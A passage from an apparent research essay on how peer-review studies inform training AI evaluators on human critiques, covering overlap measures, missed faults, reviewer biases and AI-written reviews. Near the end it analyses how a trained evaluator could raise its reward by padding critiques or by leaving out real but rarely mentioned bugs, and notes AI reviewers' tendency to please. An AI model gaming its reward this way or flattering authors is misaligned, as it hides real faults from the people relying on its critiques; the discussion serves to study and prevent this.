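Coverage also depends on how much each reviewer writes. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, counted the separate weaknesses in human reviews from two machine-learning conferences in 2025. The mean was 5.58 per review, with a standard deviation of 4.40. In the Kim study, the shortest review made one point and the longest made 72.

A figure for "overlap" between reviews means little unless the study states which measure it used. If one reviewer makes three points, another makes twelve, and they have two in common, the long review covers 67% of the short one's points, but the short review covers only 17% of the long one's. Other measures treat the two reviews symmetrically. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared points by the number of distinct points that either reviewer made, which gives 2/13, or 15%. The Dice coefficient divides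 twice the number of shared points by the sum of the two reviews' point counts, which gives 4/15, or 27%.

This causes a problem for critique supervision. If the three-point review is the reference critique and evaluators are scored by the share of their points that match it, an evaluator that writes the twelve-point review scores only two out of twelve, even though it found two of the three faults in the reference. An evaluator that writes only those two points gets a perfect score. Scoring by the share of the reference covered gives both evaluators two out of three, with no credit for the ten extra points. Neither score measures whether those ten points were right.

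But differences in length can't explain most of the disagreement. If the long review included all the short review's points, coverage would be 100% in one direction and 25% in the other, for an average of 62.5%. That is far above anything these studies found, so reviewers must also be choosing different points.

Review length doesn't explain the result for rejected papers either. Żurawicki and colleagues found an average of 5.93 weaknesses in reviews of rejected papers and 5.24 in reviews of accepted ones. A longer review has more chances to match, but a difference that small would raise coverage only from about 24% to about 27%, well below the 43.80% at ICLR.

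### Broad types and specific criticisms

The definition of a point can change measured agreement more than anything else. In the rice example, Ana objected to keeping rice for two weeks and Ben objected to leaving it out overnight. They agree if "gives incorrect information" counts as a single type of fault, but not if they have to identify the same piece of incorrect information.

In *Digital Socrates*, Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) used eight similarly broad types of flaw, such as incorrect information or incomplete reasoning. Crowdworkers marked which types they found in AI models' explanations of their answers to multiple-choice questions on school science and common sense. Three AI critics then named the main flaw in each explanation. Their choices overlapped with the crowdworkers' in 81% to 84% of cases.

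The figures don't show that critics of short answers mostly agree, although these explanations are much closer to the AI answers that paid annotators judge than a scientific paper is. The figures compare AI critics with people, not people with each other, and overlap is easy to achieve with so few types. If the crowdworkers between them marked three of the eight types, for example, a critic choosing a type at random would overlap with them 38% of the time. It is also unclear how much of the high figure comes from the types being broad and how much from the texts being short, which leaves fewer places to find fault.

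Agreement is more mixed for categories of weakness in scientific papers. Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *CLAIMCHECK*, studied how reviews dispute the claims of papers that NeurIPS had rejected. In a pilot, five AI researchers read the same criticisms and put each one into one or more categories. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.78 down to 0, the level expected by chance:

| Category of weakness | Alpha |
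|---|---|
| Lack of novelty | 0.78 |
| Related work | 0.52 |
| Insufficient evidence | 0.45 |
| Contradictory evidence | 0.18 |
| Lack of clarity | 0.00 |

The pilot covered only five reviews, so the individual values are rough. Some of the disagreement came from wording. For example, a reviewer who writes that it is "unclear" how a method differs from earlier ones is complaining about novelty, but an annotator may reasonably file the complaint under clarity. The annotators also disagreed about how to distinguish insufficient evidence from contradictory evidence.

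The researchers in this pilot were given the criticisms and only had to say what kind each one was. Reviewers writing their own critiques must also decide what to criticise, so the alphas measure an easier kind of agreement than coverage does. Even so, agreement fell when the annotators had the more specific task of picking out which of the paper's claims each criticism disputed, mostly from a ready-made list. Ou and colleagues measured this agreement with F1, which for two people's selections is the same as the Dice coefficient above. It was 0.46 when similar wording earned partial credit and 0.29 when the claims had to be identical.

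So part of the measured disagreement between reviewers may be disagreement about what a criticism means. The people who check matchers face the same problem. Three members of the team behind the 2023 study independently judged whether the two reviewers' points in each of 800 pairs made the same criticism, and two of them gave the same answer about 90% of the time. That is good agreement, but careful readers still differed on about one pair in ten.

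These studies use different measures and materials, so their figures don't form a single scale from broad to specific. The cleanest comparison is within the Kim study, where the papers, reviewers and matcher stay the same and only the matching rule changes. Coverage is 43.8% when any shared target counts as a match, and 25.8% when the criticism must also be the same. A broader rule should also raise coverage for paid annotators, since it can only turn non-matches into matches, but the size of the effect may be quite different.

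A developer could therefore raise measured agreement between annotators by merging their points into broad types. But an evaluator could then get credit for calling the rice answer "factually wrong" without finding either unsafe instruction. A more useful rule is to treat two points as the same if one correction would satisfy both critics. Ana wants a shorter storage time and Ben wants the rice in the fridge sooner. An answer that fixed only one of these problems would still be unsafe, so a reference critique needs to list them separately.

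## Why critics name different faults

In her critique of the rice answer, Ana objects to the two weeks in the fridge but doesn't mention the night on the counter. She may have missed it. She may have noticed it but stopped writing because the two weeks were enough to condemn the answer. She may have misread "overnight" as "for an hour", or she may think that leaving rice out is a small risk. She may also have been tired, and would have mentioned it on another day. Her critique looks the same in all five cases, but each case means something different for a developer who wants to train on it.

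Some of these differences are noise, which varies randomly from critic to critic, so adding more critics averages it out. Others are bias that critics share, which remains however many critics there are. Others are legitimate, because two competent people who know the same facts can still disagree about what matters.

| Source of difference | Usual kind | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| One critic missed the fault | Noise | Bias, if nearly everyone misses the same kind of fault |
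| One critic noticed it but left it out | Noise, if critics stop at different points | Bias, if instructions or habits make them omit the same things |
| One critic made a mistake | Noise | Bias, if critics share a misconception |
| The critics have different standards of severity | Legitimate | A mistake, if one of them lacks a relevant fact |
| One critic is inconsistent from day to day | Noise | |

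### Missed faults

To measure how many faults critics miss, researchers need to know which faults are there. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, three papers describing experiments that were supposed to assign treatments by chance. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, where the treatment groups weren't really chosen by chance. Even so, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection caught it.

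Real reviews could overlap as little as they do just because reviewers miss errors, even if they don't disagree about anything. If every reviewer finds an average of 2.58 of nine errors, or 29%, at random, then an error in one review has a 29% chance of appearing in another. Coverage would therefore be 29%, which is within the range of 14% to 35% found in real reviews. Some errors are easier to spot than others, which would raise coverage. Real papers may also have many more than nine things to criticise, which would lower it.

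Some reviewers were also much more thorough than others. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors each reviewer found in the first paper. If all the reviewers had been equally thorough and had found each error independently of the others, it would have been at most about 1.4.

Training made little difference. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same trial, compares reviewers who attended a one-day workshop, reviewers given a self-teaching package and an untrained group. On the second paper, two to three months after training, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors, the self-taught group 3.14 and the untrained group 2.13. On the third paper the figures were 3.18, 3.37 and 2.71, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant after the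 researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviewed ten trials and concluded that training may do little or nothing for the quality of reviews. Its only evidence on finding errors seems to come from the *BMJ* trial, so it isn't independent confirmation.

People miss plain contradictions too. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) asked 260 readers to search the tables and figures of a published paper for statements that couldn't both be true. There were 39, and the average reader missed 95% of them. Half of the readers were medical students and the median time spent was 20 minutes, so journal reviewers might do better. But readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5%. The readers also found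 two discrepancies that the researchers had missed in their own long analysis, so even a list that experts compile carefully can be incomplete.

Groups of reviewers leave gaps as well. In the *Nature*-family study, about 26% of the points made by three AI models from late 2025 did not appear in any human review of the same paper. Scientists judged 48% of those points correct, significant and well supported, the same share as for points from each paper's best human reviewer. Kim and colleagues describe an AI reviewer that compared a paper's equations with its code and found an ambiguity no other reviewer had raised. The scientist rating the point was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long. If most reviewers skip the code for the same reason, the missing criticism is a bias, and adding another reviewer won't help much.

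The best evidence on paid annotators comes from an OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors, from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reviewed the code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent 50 minutes on a critique, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than AI critics based on GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The AI critics are long out of date, but the experiment is still good evidence that experienced annotators miss a lot, even in work much shorter than a scientific paper.

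The contractors also compared critiques of the same code, and they agreed more about which was better when they had a description of a known bug. They agreed less on unmodified code, which had no such description, and training on those comparisons produced worse critics. This fits the idea that annotators often disagree because one of them has missed a fault. But a description also shows everyone which fault to care about, so it may settle disputes over severity too. It could even increase agreement by drawing attention away from other real bugs. A developer who gives annotators a list of known faults should therefore let them add to it.

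### Faults noticed but left out

Reviewers don't always write down everything they see. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in another *BMJ* test, in which the editor planted eight errors in a paper. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering a fuller list, which the journal never requested. Someone scoring that review by counting errors would assume Greenhalgh had missed every flaw that wasn't listed.

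Some guidance tells reviewers to do what Greenhalgh did. In *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015) tell a reviewer who finds a truly fatal flaw to stop, report it, and say that the rest of the paper has not been reviewed. Stopping early saves time when the only question is whether to publish, but it makes the review a poor reference critique.

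Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers in their trial stopped once they had found enough errors to recommend rejection. That may be true of some, but it can't be the main reason reviewers reported so few errors, because those who didn't recommend rejection reported even fewer than those who did. At machine-learning conferences, reviews of rejected papers list slightly more weaknesses than reviews of accepted ones, which also suggests that early stopping is uncommon or has little effect.

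Omission may matter more with paid annotators, because their instructions can force it. Under HelpSteer3's limit of 250 words, someone who saw ten problems would have to choose among them. If annotators chose at random, adding more of them could reduce the resulting noise. But if they all put factual errors first and dropped complaints about tone, adding annotators wouldn't fill the gap, and an evaluator trained on their critiques would learn that tone rarely matters. Developers could estimate how much annotators omit by asking some of them, after they submit a critique, whether they noticed anything else. Developers could also show annotators a fault that someone else found and ask whether they had seen it, though people may be reluctant to admit that they hadn't.

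### Mistakes

If most differences between critiques came from mistakes, a developer could discard points that only one critic made. In the *Nature*-family study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 points from human and AI reviews. They judged whether each point was correct, rated the significance of the correct points, and judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

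| | Top-rated human reviewer | Lowest-rated human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct points | 92.3% | 79.1% |
| Average significance of correct points (0 to 2) | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Enough evidence, among correct points that mattered | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Correct, significant and well supported | 48.2% | 36.2% |

The same scientists chose the best and worst reviewers and rated their points, which probably widened the gap between the columns. To count as correct, a point had to be clearly stated as well as true, and raters were told to fail it if they had even slight doubt. Some failed points were therefore badly worded rather than false.

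These figures mean that most unmatched criticisms are correct. About 74% of one reviewer's criticisms have no match in another's review. If the same is true of the lowest-rated reviewers, and all their incorrect criticisms are unmatched, then at most 28% (20.9 / 74.2) of their unmatched criticisms are incorrect. The same calculation gives 10% for the top-rated reviewers. Discarding every unmatched criticism would therefore remove at least two correct ones for each incorrect one, and often more.

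Identifying the bad ones is harder. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same points independently.

| Question | Points compared | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The second row covers only points that both scientists called correct, so we can work out how many points received each combination of ratings. Both scientists called 743 points correct and 36 incorrect, and they disagreed on the other 129. Of the 165 points that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 22%. One expert's rejection is therefore a poor reason to delete a point, even though it is usually safe to assume a point is correct.

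Some critics' mistakes are easy to confirm. One AI reviewer complained that a study of air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known error in climate models, but the scientist checking the claim found the correction in the paper, including its equation. A mistake like this is noise when one critic skims a passage that others read. If many critics share a false belief, such as that cooked rice is safe at room temperature, the mistake becomes bias, because a majority vote would confirm it.

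### Different standards of severity

The scientists disagreed about the significance of 298 points, sometimes widely, and about the correctness of 129. Of the 743 correct points, 160 got the lowest significance rating from at least one scientist, meaning the point was so minor that the reviewer should have left it out.

The gap between 85.8% agreement on correctness and 59.9% on significance exaggerates the contrast, though. Nearly all points were correct, so the scientists would often agree on correctness by chance. Significance had three levels instead of two, which made chance agreement less likely. Kappa, which adjusts for both, is about the same for the two questions, so the scientists were not clearly better at telling correct points from incorrect ones than at telling important points from trivial ones.

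In one such dispute, an AI reviewer criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing but called the complaint irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps them internally and nobody in the field expects authors to release them. A supporter of open science could accept those facts and still think the omission is serious. The disagreement is legitimate, and averaging the two views would give a standard that neither person holds. Of scientists' 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, 100 were about points that ignored a field's norms or demanded too much, compared with 37 about information that the AI had wrongly called missing.

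Cole and colleagues agreed that some discrepancies in the trial report were more serious than others, but couldn't agree among themselves on which ones. Del Mar and Hoffmann likewise warn that one reviewer may consider a flaw fatal when another thinks it can be fixed.

Different standards also affect how reviewers turn reasons into verdicts. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, collected scores and written critiques from 43 reviewers of 25 applications. Reviewers who listed the same number of strengths and weaknesses didn't give consistent scores. But a count treats a fatal flaw and a typing error as equal, so reviewers with identical standards could list the same number of weaknesses and still give different scores.

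A later experiment avoids this problem because all the reviewers read the same account of a proposal's strengths and weaknesses. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) gave 605 experienced reviewers short assessments of invented proposals, written as if by a reviewer who had read the full application. Each participant scored one excellent proposal and one with a risky research plan, a risky lead investigator, or both, on a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). When only the plan was risky, the most common score for the plan was 5, but just 24% of reviewers gave it. Given the reported spread of scores, two reviewers picked at random would typically differ by about 1.5 points, so reviewers who read about the same faults still disagreed about how much those faults mattered.

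Faults in one area also worsened scores in others. The description of the research environment (the institution and its facilities) was the same in every version of the weaker proposal, but its average score was 1.95 when only the plan was risky, 2.49 when only the investigator was, and 3.01 when both were. Schmaling and Gallo suggest that weaknesses are more noticeable than strengths and affect how reviewers judge everything else, though they call this speculative. Some reviewers may instead have reasoned that a good institution wouldn't back a weak investigator. Each average comes from about 200 reviewers, so the shift is not due to a few harsh individuals. If the shift is an error, adding reviewers would not remove it. A developer who wants separate ratings of accuracy and style could check for the same effect by adding a factual error to an answer and seeing whether its style rating falls.

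### Inconsistency within one person

Critics seem to differ in their standards partly because the same person judges differently on different days. Schmaling and Gallo measured this by having 83 of the reviewers score the same two proposals again after two weeks. They found no earlier measurements of this kind for grant reviewers.

Each of their calculations uses scores for a single proposal, so the intraclass correlation measures the share of the variation between reviewers that persists from one occasion to the next. It is 1 if harsh reviewers stay harsh and generous ones stay generous, and 0 if reviewers swap places at random. Averaged over the overall score and the five criteria, it was 0.52 for the excellent proposal and between 0.31 and 0.47 for the weaker ones. So about half or more of the variation didn't persist, even though the proposals hadn't changed. It would be a mistake to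 treat that part, which is noise, as a set of different but defensible standards.

The individual figures are rough. For the overall score, the correlation was 0.62 when both the plan and the investigator were risky, but 0.00 when only the plan was. The 0.00 figure comes from 26 reviewers, so the true value could easily be above 0.3. The second round also replaced the numerical scale with words such as "outstanding", to stop reviewers from repeating numbers they remembered. This change may have made some reviewers look less consistent than they were.

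Schmaling and Gallo describe agreement between reviewers as much better for the excellent proposal, with an intraclass correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.26 to 0.28 for the others. But they calculated it across the six scores that each reviewer gave, so it mainly measures how similar one reviewer's scores were to each other. It is bound to fall when one part of a proposal is much weaker than the rest. The share of reviewers giving the most common score on a criterion also fell, from an average of 52% for the excellent proposal to 34% for the one with both weaknesses. This is better evidence that reviewers agreed more about the excellent proposal, although scores for an excellent proposal can't vary much because they cluster near the top of the scale.

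The experiment measured scores, and critiques may be even less stable, because a critic has to find the faults again as well as weigh them. A developer could test this by asking annotators to critique some of the same answers again a few weeks later. If a person's second critique covered only half the points in their first, 25% coverage between two people would be much weaker evidence that they disagree.

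### Reviewers chosen to differ

Editors often want their reviewers to say different things. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), the philosopher Carole Lee objects to research that treats low agreement between reviewers as a defect. An editor may choose one reviewer for knowledge of the theory and another for knowledge of the statistics, so that each examines what the other can't. Lee also draws on Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists can share values such as accuracy and simplicity but interpret and weigh them differently. On this view, two reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken.

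Some evidence supports the argument about expertise. Research cited by Kim and colleagues found that reviewers with more diverse expertise cover more of a paper and repeat each other less. Real reviewers also differ mostly over which parts of a paper to criticise, as they would if they had divided up the work. But they would differ in the same way if each overlooked most of the faults. In the *BMJ* trial, the papers were all of one familiar type and the errors were basic, such as biased randomisation, so a reviewer who didn't mention one was not leaving it to a colleague with the right expertise.

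Lee's argument about expertise applies only weakly to paid annotators. In HelpSteer3, nobody chose annotators to fill gaps in one another's knowledge, and the developers' filter favoured comments whose grades agreed, which is almost the opposite of what Lee's editor does. When one of those annotators omits a fault that another found, the cause is more likely to be an oversight or the word limit than a division of labour.

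The argument about values carries over much better. People use AI models for many purposes, and a blunt two-line answer can be ideal for one user and useless to another. Two annotators who disagree about its brevity may both be right, so a developer has to decide whose needs the evaluator should represent.

Developers could also divide the work by asking one annotator to check facts, another to check whether the answer followed the instructions, and a third to judge clarity. The annotators' critiques would then have few points in common, so developers would need to combine them into one reference critique.

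## Biases that more critics do not remove

Adding critics averages out noise but not shared bias, and a simple model of ratings shows why. Suppose each critic's rating equals the work's true quality, plus an error that all the critics share, plus an independent error of that critic's own. For the average of n critics' ratings:

error = shared error + (sum of individual errors) / n

expected squared error = (shared error)² + (variance of individual errors) / n

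If the shared error is half a point and the individual errors have a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1.25 with one critic, 0.45 with five and 0.26 with a hundred, and it never falls below 0.25 however many critics are added.

Measuring agreement doesn't reveal an error that critics share, and can even count it as reliability. Suppose all critics overrate long answers. The reliability formula treats the resulting gap between the scores of long and short answers as variation between the answers themselves. If true quality has a variance of 1, the shared error adds 0.5, and individual errors add 1.5, then a single rating has a reliability of 1.5 / 3, or 0.5, although only a third of the variation reflects quality. Averaging ten critics raises reliability to 0.91, but the share that reflects quality rises only to 0.61, and adding more critics can't raise it above 0.67.

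### Conclusions that critics like

People seem to look less hard for faults in work when they like its conclusion. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent versions of an invented study to 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology. The study tested whether rewarding children for an activity later spoils their interest in it, an effect that behaviourists mostly denied. Two groups read the same introduction and methods, but one group saw results that favoured rewards, while the other saw results that didn't, because Mahoney had swapped the labels on two curves. Reviewers rated the methods 4.2 out of 6 with the welcome results and 2.4 with the unwelcome ones.

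The manuscript also contained a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked. It described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the reviewers who received welcome results noticed the error, compared with 71.4% of those who received unwelcome results. The percentages imply 3 people out of 12 and 10 out of 14, so the difference is barely significant. Two other groups received ambiguous results, and only the discussion took a side. The pattern was reversed in these groups, where 53.8% noticed the error when the discussion favoured rewards and 28.6% when it didn't.

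A larger trial that used manuscripts with deliberate errors gives firmer support. Emerson, Warme and colleagues got reviews from 210 people at two orthopaedics journals, according to the European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). One version of the manuscript reported that a treatment made a difference and the other reported that it didn't. Both versions contained the same errors, but reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive version and 0.85 in the other. They recommended publishing the positive version 97.3% of the time and the other 80.0% of the time. They also gave the positive version's methods section a higher score, although the two methods sections were identical.

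A critique of the positive version would therefore list about half as many of the planted faults, and an evaluator trained on such critiques would learn to criticize positive findings less. Recruiting more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't change the share of them who mention a given error. Pooling every reviewer's points would narrow the gap, but only slowly.

The effect on verdicts may be smaller outside these experiments. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later field experiment in psychology that found a preference for significant results, but not a huge one. For real submissions to medical journals, *Publication bias in editorial decision making* reports that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results as for negative ones, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96, which includes both no advantage and nearly doubled odds.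 Neither finding shows how hard reviewers look for errors.

Mahoney's reviewers shared a bias because they came from one school of thought. If half of them had come from the opposing camp, the two biases might have cancelled out. Similarly, when annotators judge an AI answer on a contested political question, adding more of them hardly helps unless they hold different views.

### Who wrote the work

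Critics also judge a text by the name on it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice* with a finance paper by two of them, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. In the main comparison, reviewers accepted an invitation that named no author, then received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither.

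| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Reviewers' reasons shifted along with their verdicts. When Smith's name was on the paper, they rated it higher on all six questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures were appropriate. A laureate's record may be some evidence that a paper is good, but it is hardly evidence about whether figures the reviewer can see are appropriate. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which one favourable impression raises every other rating. The reverse happened with a grant proposal, where one weakness lowered the ratings of other parts.

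A majority vote would make the bias worse, because extra votes cancel out the individual differences that sometimes work against it. If reviewers decided independently at the rates in the table, a majority of three would reject the paper 13% of the time under Smith's name and 72% of the time under Inoua's. With nine reviewers, the figures would be 3% and 83%.

The experiment used one paper and an extreme pair of authors, so most names probably have less effect. Developers can also avoid this bias in annotators by not telling them which model wrote an answer. It is harder to avoid when an evaluator learns from existing reviews of signed work. One known worry about AI reviewers, listed in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), is that they learn from human data to favour authors for their institution, seniority or fame.

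### Length

Longer critiques get better ratings even when the extra words add nothing. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the reviewed paper's abstract, and writing out answers the reviewer had already given as multiple-choice ratings. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Then 458 researchers each rated one review, either original or padded. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73.

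Padding had the largest effect on ratings of whether the review "covers all the required aspects", raising them by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. Senior researchers who had overseen reviews at the conference also rated padded reviews higher, by 0.39 points overall, compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers. There were too few senior researchers to tell whether experience reduced the effect.

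If a developer asks people to rate critiques and then trains an evaluator to write the kind they rate highly, the evaluator can get a higher reward by repeating itself. Goldberg and colleagues point out that AI judges also favour long answers, so replacing the human raters with a model wouldn't fix this. However, each participant saw only one version, and people comparing a padded critique with its original side by side might notice the padding.

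People are also poor judges of critiques of their own work. Goldberg and colleagues compared how an author rated two reviews of the same paper. The two reviews were similar in length, and other researchers had rated them about equally good. On average, authors rated the review that recommended acceptance 1.41 points higher than the one that recommended rejection. A developer who asks users to rate critiques of their own drafts should expect a similar preference for praise.

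### What critics look for

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, compared the comments of human reviewers and three AI reviewing systems on 70 machine-learning papers. They grouped the comments by subject and counted who had written them.

| Subject of comment | Share written by humans |
|---|---|
| Novelty and the paper as a whole | 80% |
| Notation and other surface matters | 39% |
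| Claims | 38% |
| Mathematics and derivations | 35% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 32% |
| All comments | 39% |

The AI systems wrote more comments overall, but a human comment was about six times as likely as an AI comment to be about novelty or the paper as a whole.

The setup probably exaggerates this difference. Such systems also write a general assessment of the paper, but Nguyen and colleagues left it out to focus on comments about particular passages. One system's main prompt also includes instructions to check for problems such as mathematical errors, inconsistent notation and overstated claims.

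*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) found a related difference when AI models filled in the same "weaknesses" and "questions" sections as human reviewers at ICLR. Humans more often criticised a paper's framing or contribution and asked questions that pointed towards a revision. The AI reviews had more explanation and more explicit arguments. A prompt that stressed the importance of the problem and the paper's contribution closed some of the gaps, but mostly made the models do more of what they already did.

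Authors seem to notice the same weakness. In a survey at AAAI-26, a conference that gave every paper an AI review, they ranked weak big-picture judgement as the AI reviews' main fault, ahead of nitpicking and wordiness, according to Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*

Human reviewers also miss valid points. Scientists in the *Nature*-family study made 132 comments praising an AI reviewer for doing something better than people. Of these, 45 were about checking statistics and methods, and 28 were about reading the paper's code. Kim and colleagues found that 81.8% of the points made only by AI reviewers were correct, close to the 84.4% for AI points that a human had also made. So the fact that no human reviewer made a point is almost no evidence against it.

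An evaluator trained to match human critiques would learn to leave out real flaws that few critics mention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each human critic has a 30% chance of mentioning each of three weak comparisons in a paper and a 2% chance of mentioning a bug in its code. The evaluator's reward is the share of its points that appear in one critic's review. Its expected reward is 30% if it lists only the three weak comparisons, and 23% if it adds the bug. Adding the bug lowers the reward almost as much as adding a false point would, even though there is no evidence in the training data that the bug report is false.

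Pooling the points of five critics doesn't solve this. Each weak comparison now has an 83% chance of being in the reference, but the bug has only a 10% chance, so mentioning the bug cuts the expected reward from 83% to 65%. Rewarding the evaluator for the share of the reference it covers would remove the penalty, but would also give the evaluator little reason to learn to read code.

Critics who never open the code give a paper the same score whether or not the code has a bug. An evaluator trained to predict their scores will learn to give bugs no weight.

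### Instructions

Annotators can share a bias because a developer gave them all the same instructions. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators on coding tasks to say whether the code had enough explanatory comments and followed best practice, as set out in Google's guidance. Other annotators then edited the answers to address the feedback. The edited coding answers were longer by an average of 782 characters, or 35%, while general answers grew by only 34 characters and answers to science and multilingual tasks got slightly shorter.

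Wang and colleagues suggest that the editors probably added comments and explanation to the code, or made it handle cases that the original had missed. Adding comments and explanation would fit the instruction closely, but handling more cases could just be better programming. Wang and colleagues didn't compare annotators who were given different instructions, so the data can't show how much of the growth the instruction caused.

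Telling annotators to look for code comments introduces a bias only if users don't want more comments. A beginner may welcome comments on every line, while an experienced programmer would delete them. Hiring more annotators won't reveal which users the instruction suits, because they will all follow it. A developer could find out by giving the same answers to a second group of annotators without the instruction and comparing what the two groups criticise.

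### Critiques that AI wrote

Some supposedly human critiques come from AI models. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, classified 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 (15,899 reviews) as fully AI-generated. It found some AI use in over half, though reviewers were allowed to use AI to polish their wording, as Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* notes. Pangram has a commercial interest in such findings, but reports that its detector never confused fully human reviews with fully AI-generated ones in its own tests.

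Reviewers' own accounts also suggest widespread use. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, the organisers banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous follow-up survey with 1,486 respondents. Of those under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a use that it prohibited. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, but that doesn't show that AI help is harmless, because people under both policies used it.

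Fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for fully human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram attributes the difference to the models' tendency to please. Fichtl and colleagues found a much larger gap when they had models choose the scores for 50 papers from the same conference. Human reviewers had given those papers an average of 4.3, GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and two other models gave them 7.9. Perhaps many reviewers who took their text from a model still chose the score themselves. If so, an evaluator trained on those reviews would learn to connect a model's reasons with a human's score.

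AI-written reviews also inflate agreement. In the *Nature*-family study, the match rate for pairs of points was 20.9% between two AI reviewers, 3.4% between two humans and 5.1% between one of each. If a share f of the reviews are AI-written, the expected rate is:

f² × 20.9% + 2f(1 − f) × 5.1% + (1 − f)² × 3.4%

If f is 21%, as at ICLR, this gives 4.7%, about 40% more than for humans alone. If f is 50%, it gives 8.6%. Part of the increase comes from the AI reviewers' limit of five points each, since short reviews that agree will match on a larger share of their pairs. Coverage, estimated from the pair rates as before, would rise less, from about 26% to 30% in the first case and 38% in the second. But the AI reviewers in the study were three different models, and reviewers who all use the same model might overlap more. Someone who measured agreement without knowing who wrote the reviews could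 conclude that the reviewers had become more consistent.

AI-written critiques may be as good as the ones they replace, or better. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they tried. Li objects that they used one AI model to judge another's reviews, although models tend to produce similar judgments, and that the former editors they also consulted hadn't read the papers closely enough. But even excellent AI critiques would be a problem in a dataset of supposedly independent human opinions.

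Paid annotators have the same temptation. Wang and colleagues prohibited theirs from using language models, but the ICML survey shows that people break such rules. Suppose three out of five annotators submit the same model's critique and score, and that the model's error is as large as a person's. The variance of the average is then (3/5)² + 2 × (1/5)² = 0.44 times that of a single critic, instead of the 0.20 that five independent critics would give. About 2.3 independent critics would give the same variance.

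## How human critiques become a training signal

A developer can train an evaluator to imitate the annotators' critiques, or reward it for making the same points in its own. Both methods depend on what the annotators wrote down, which is sometimes very little.

### What annotators write

One of the two critique formats in HelpSteer3 is a 50-to-250-word comment on how helpful an answer was. Zhilin Wang and colleagues showed annotators two answers to the same prompt, one at a time, and let them look back at both before finishing so that they wouldn't be too harsh about minor faults. These critiques average about 440 characters, or 75 words.

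The other format is a comparison. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to say which of two answers was better and by how much, and to justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. The release has 40,476 comparisons. All three reward designs described below cite it, though examples from one of them show the short justifications joined to the longer critiques. The 50-word limit forces annotators to leave out even more than the 250-word limit does.

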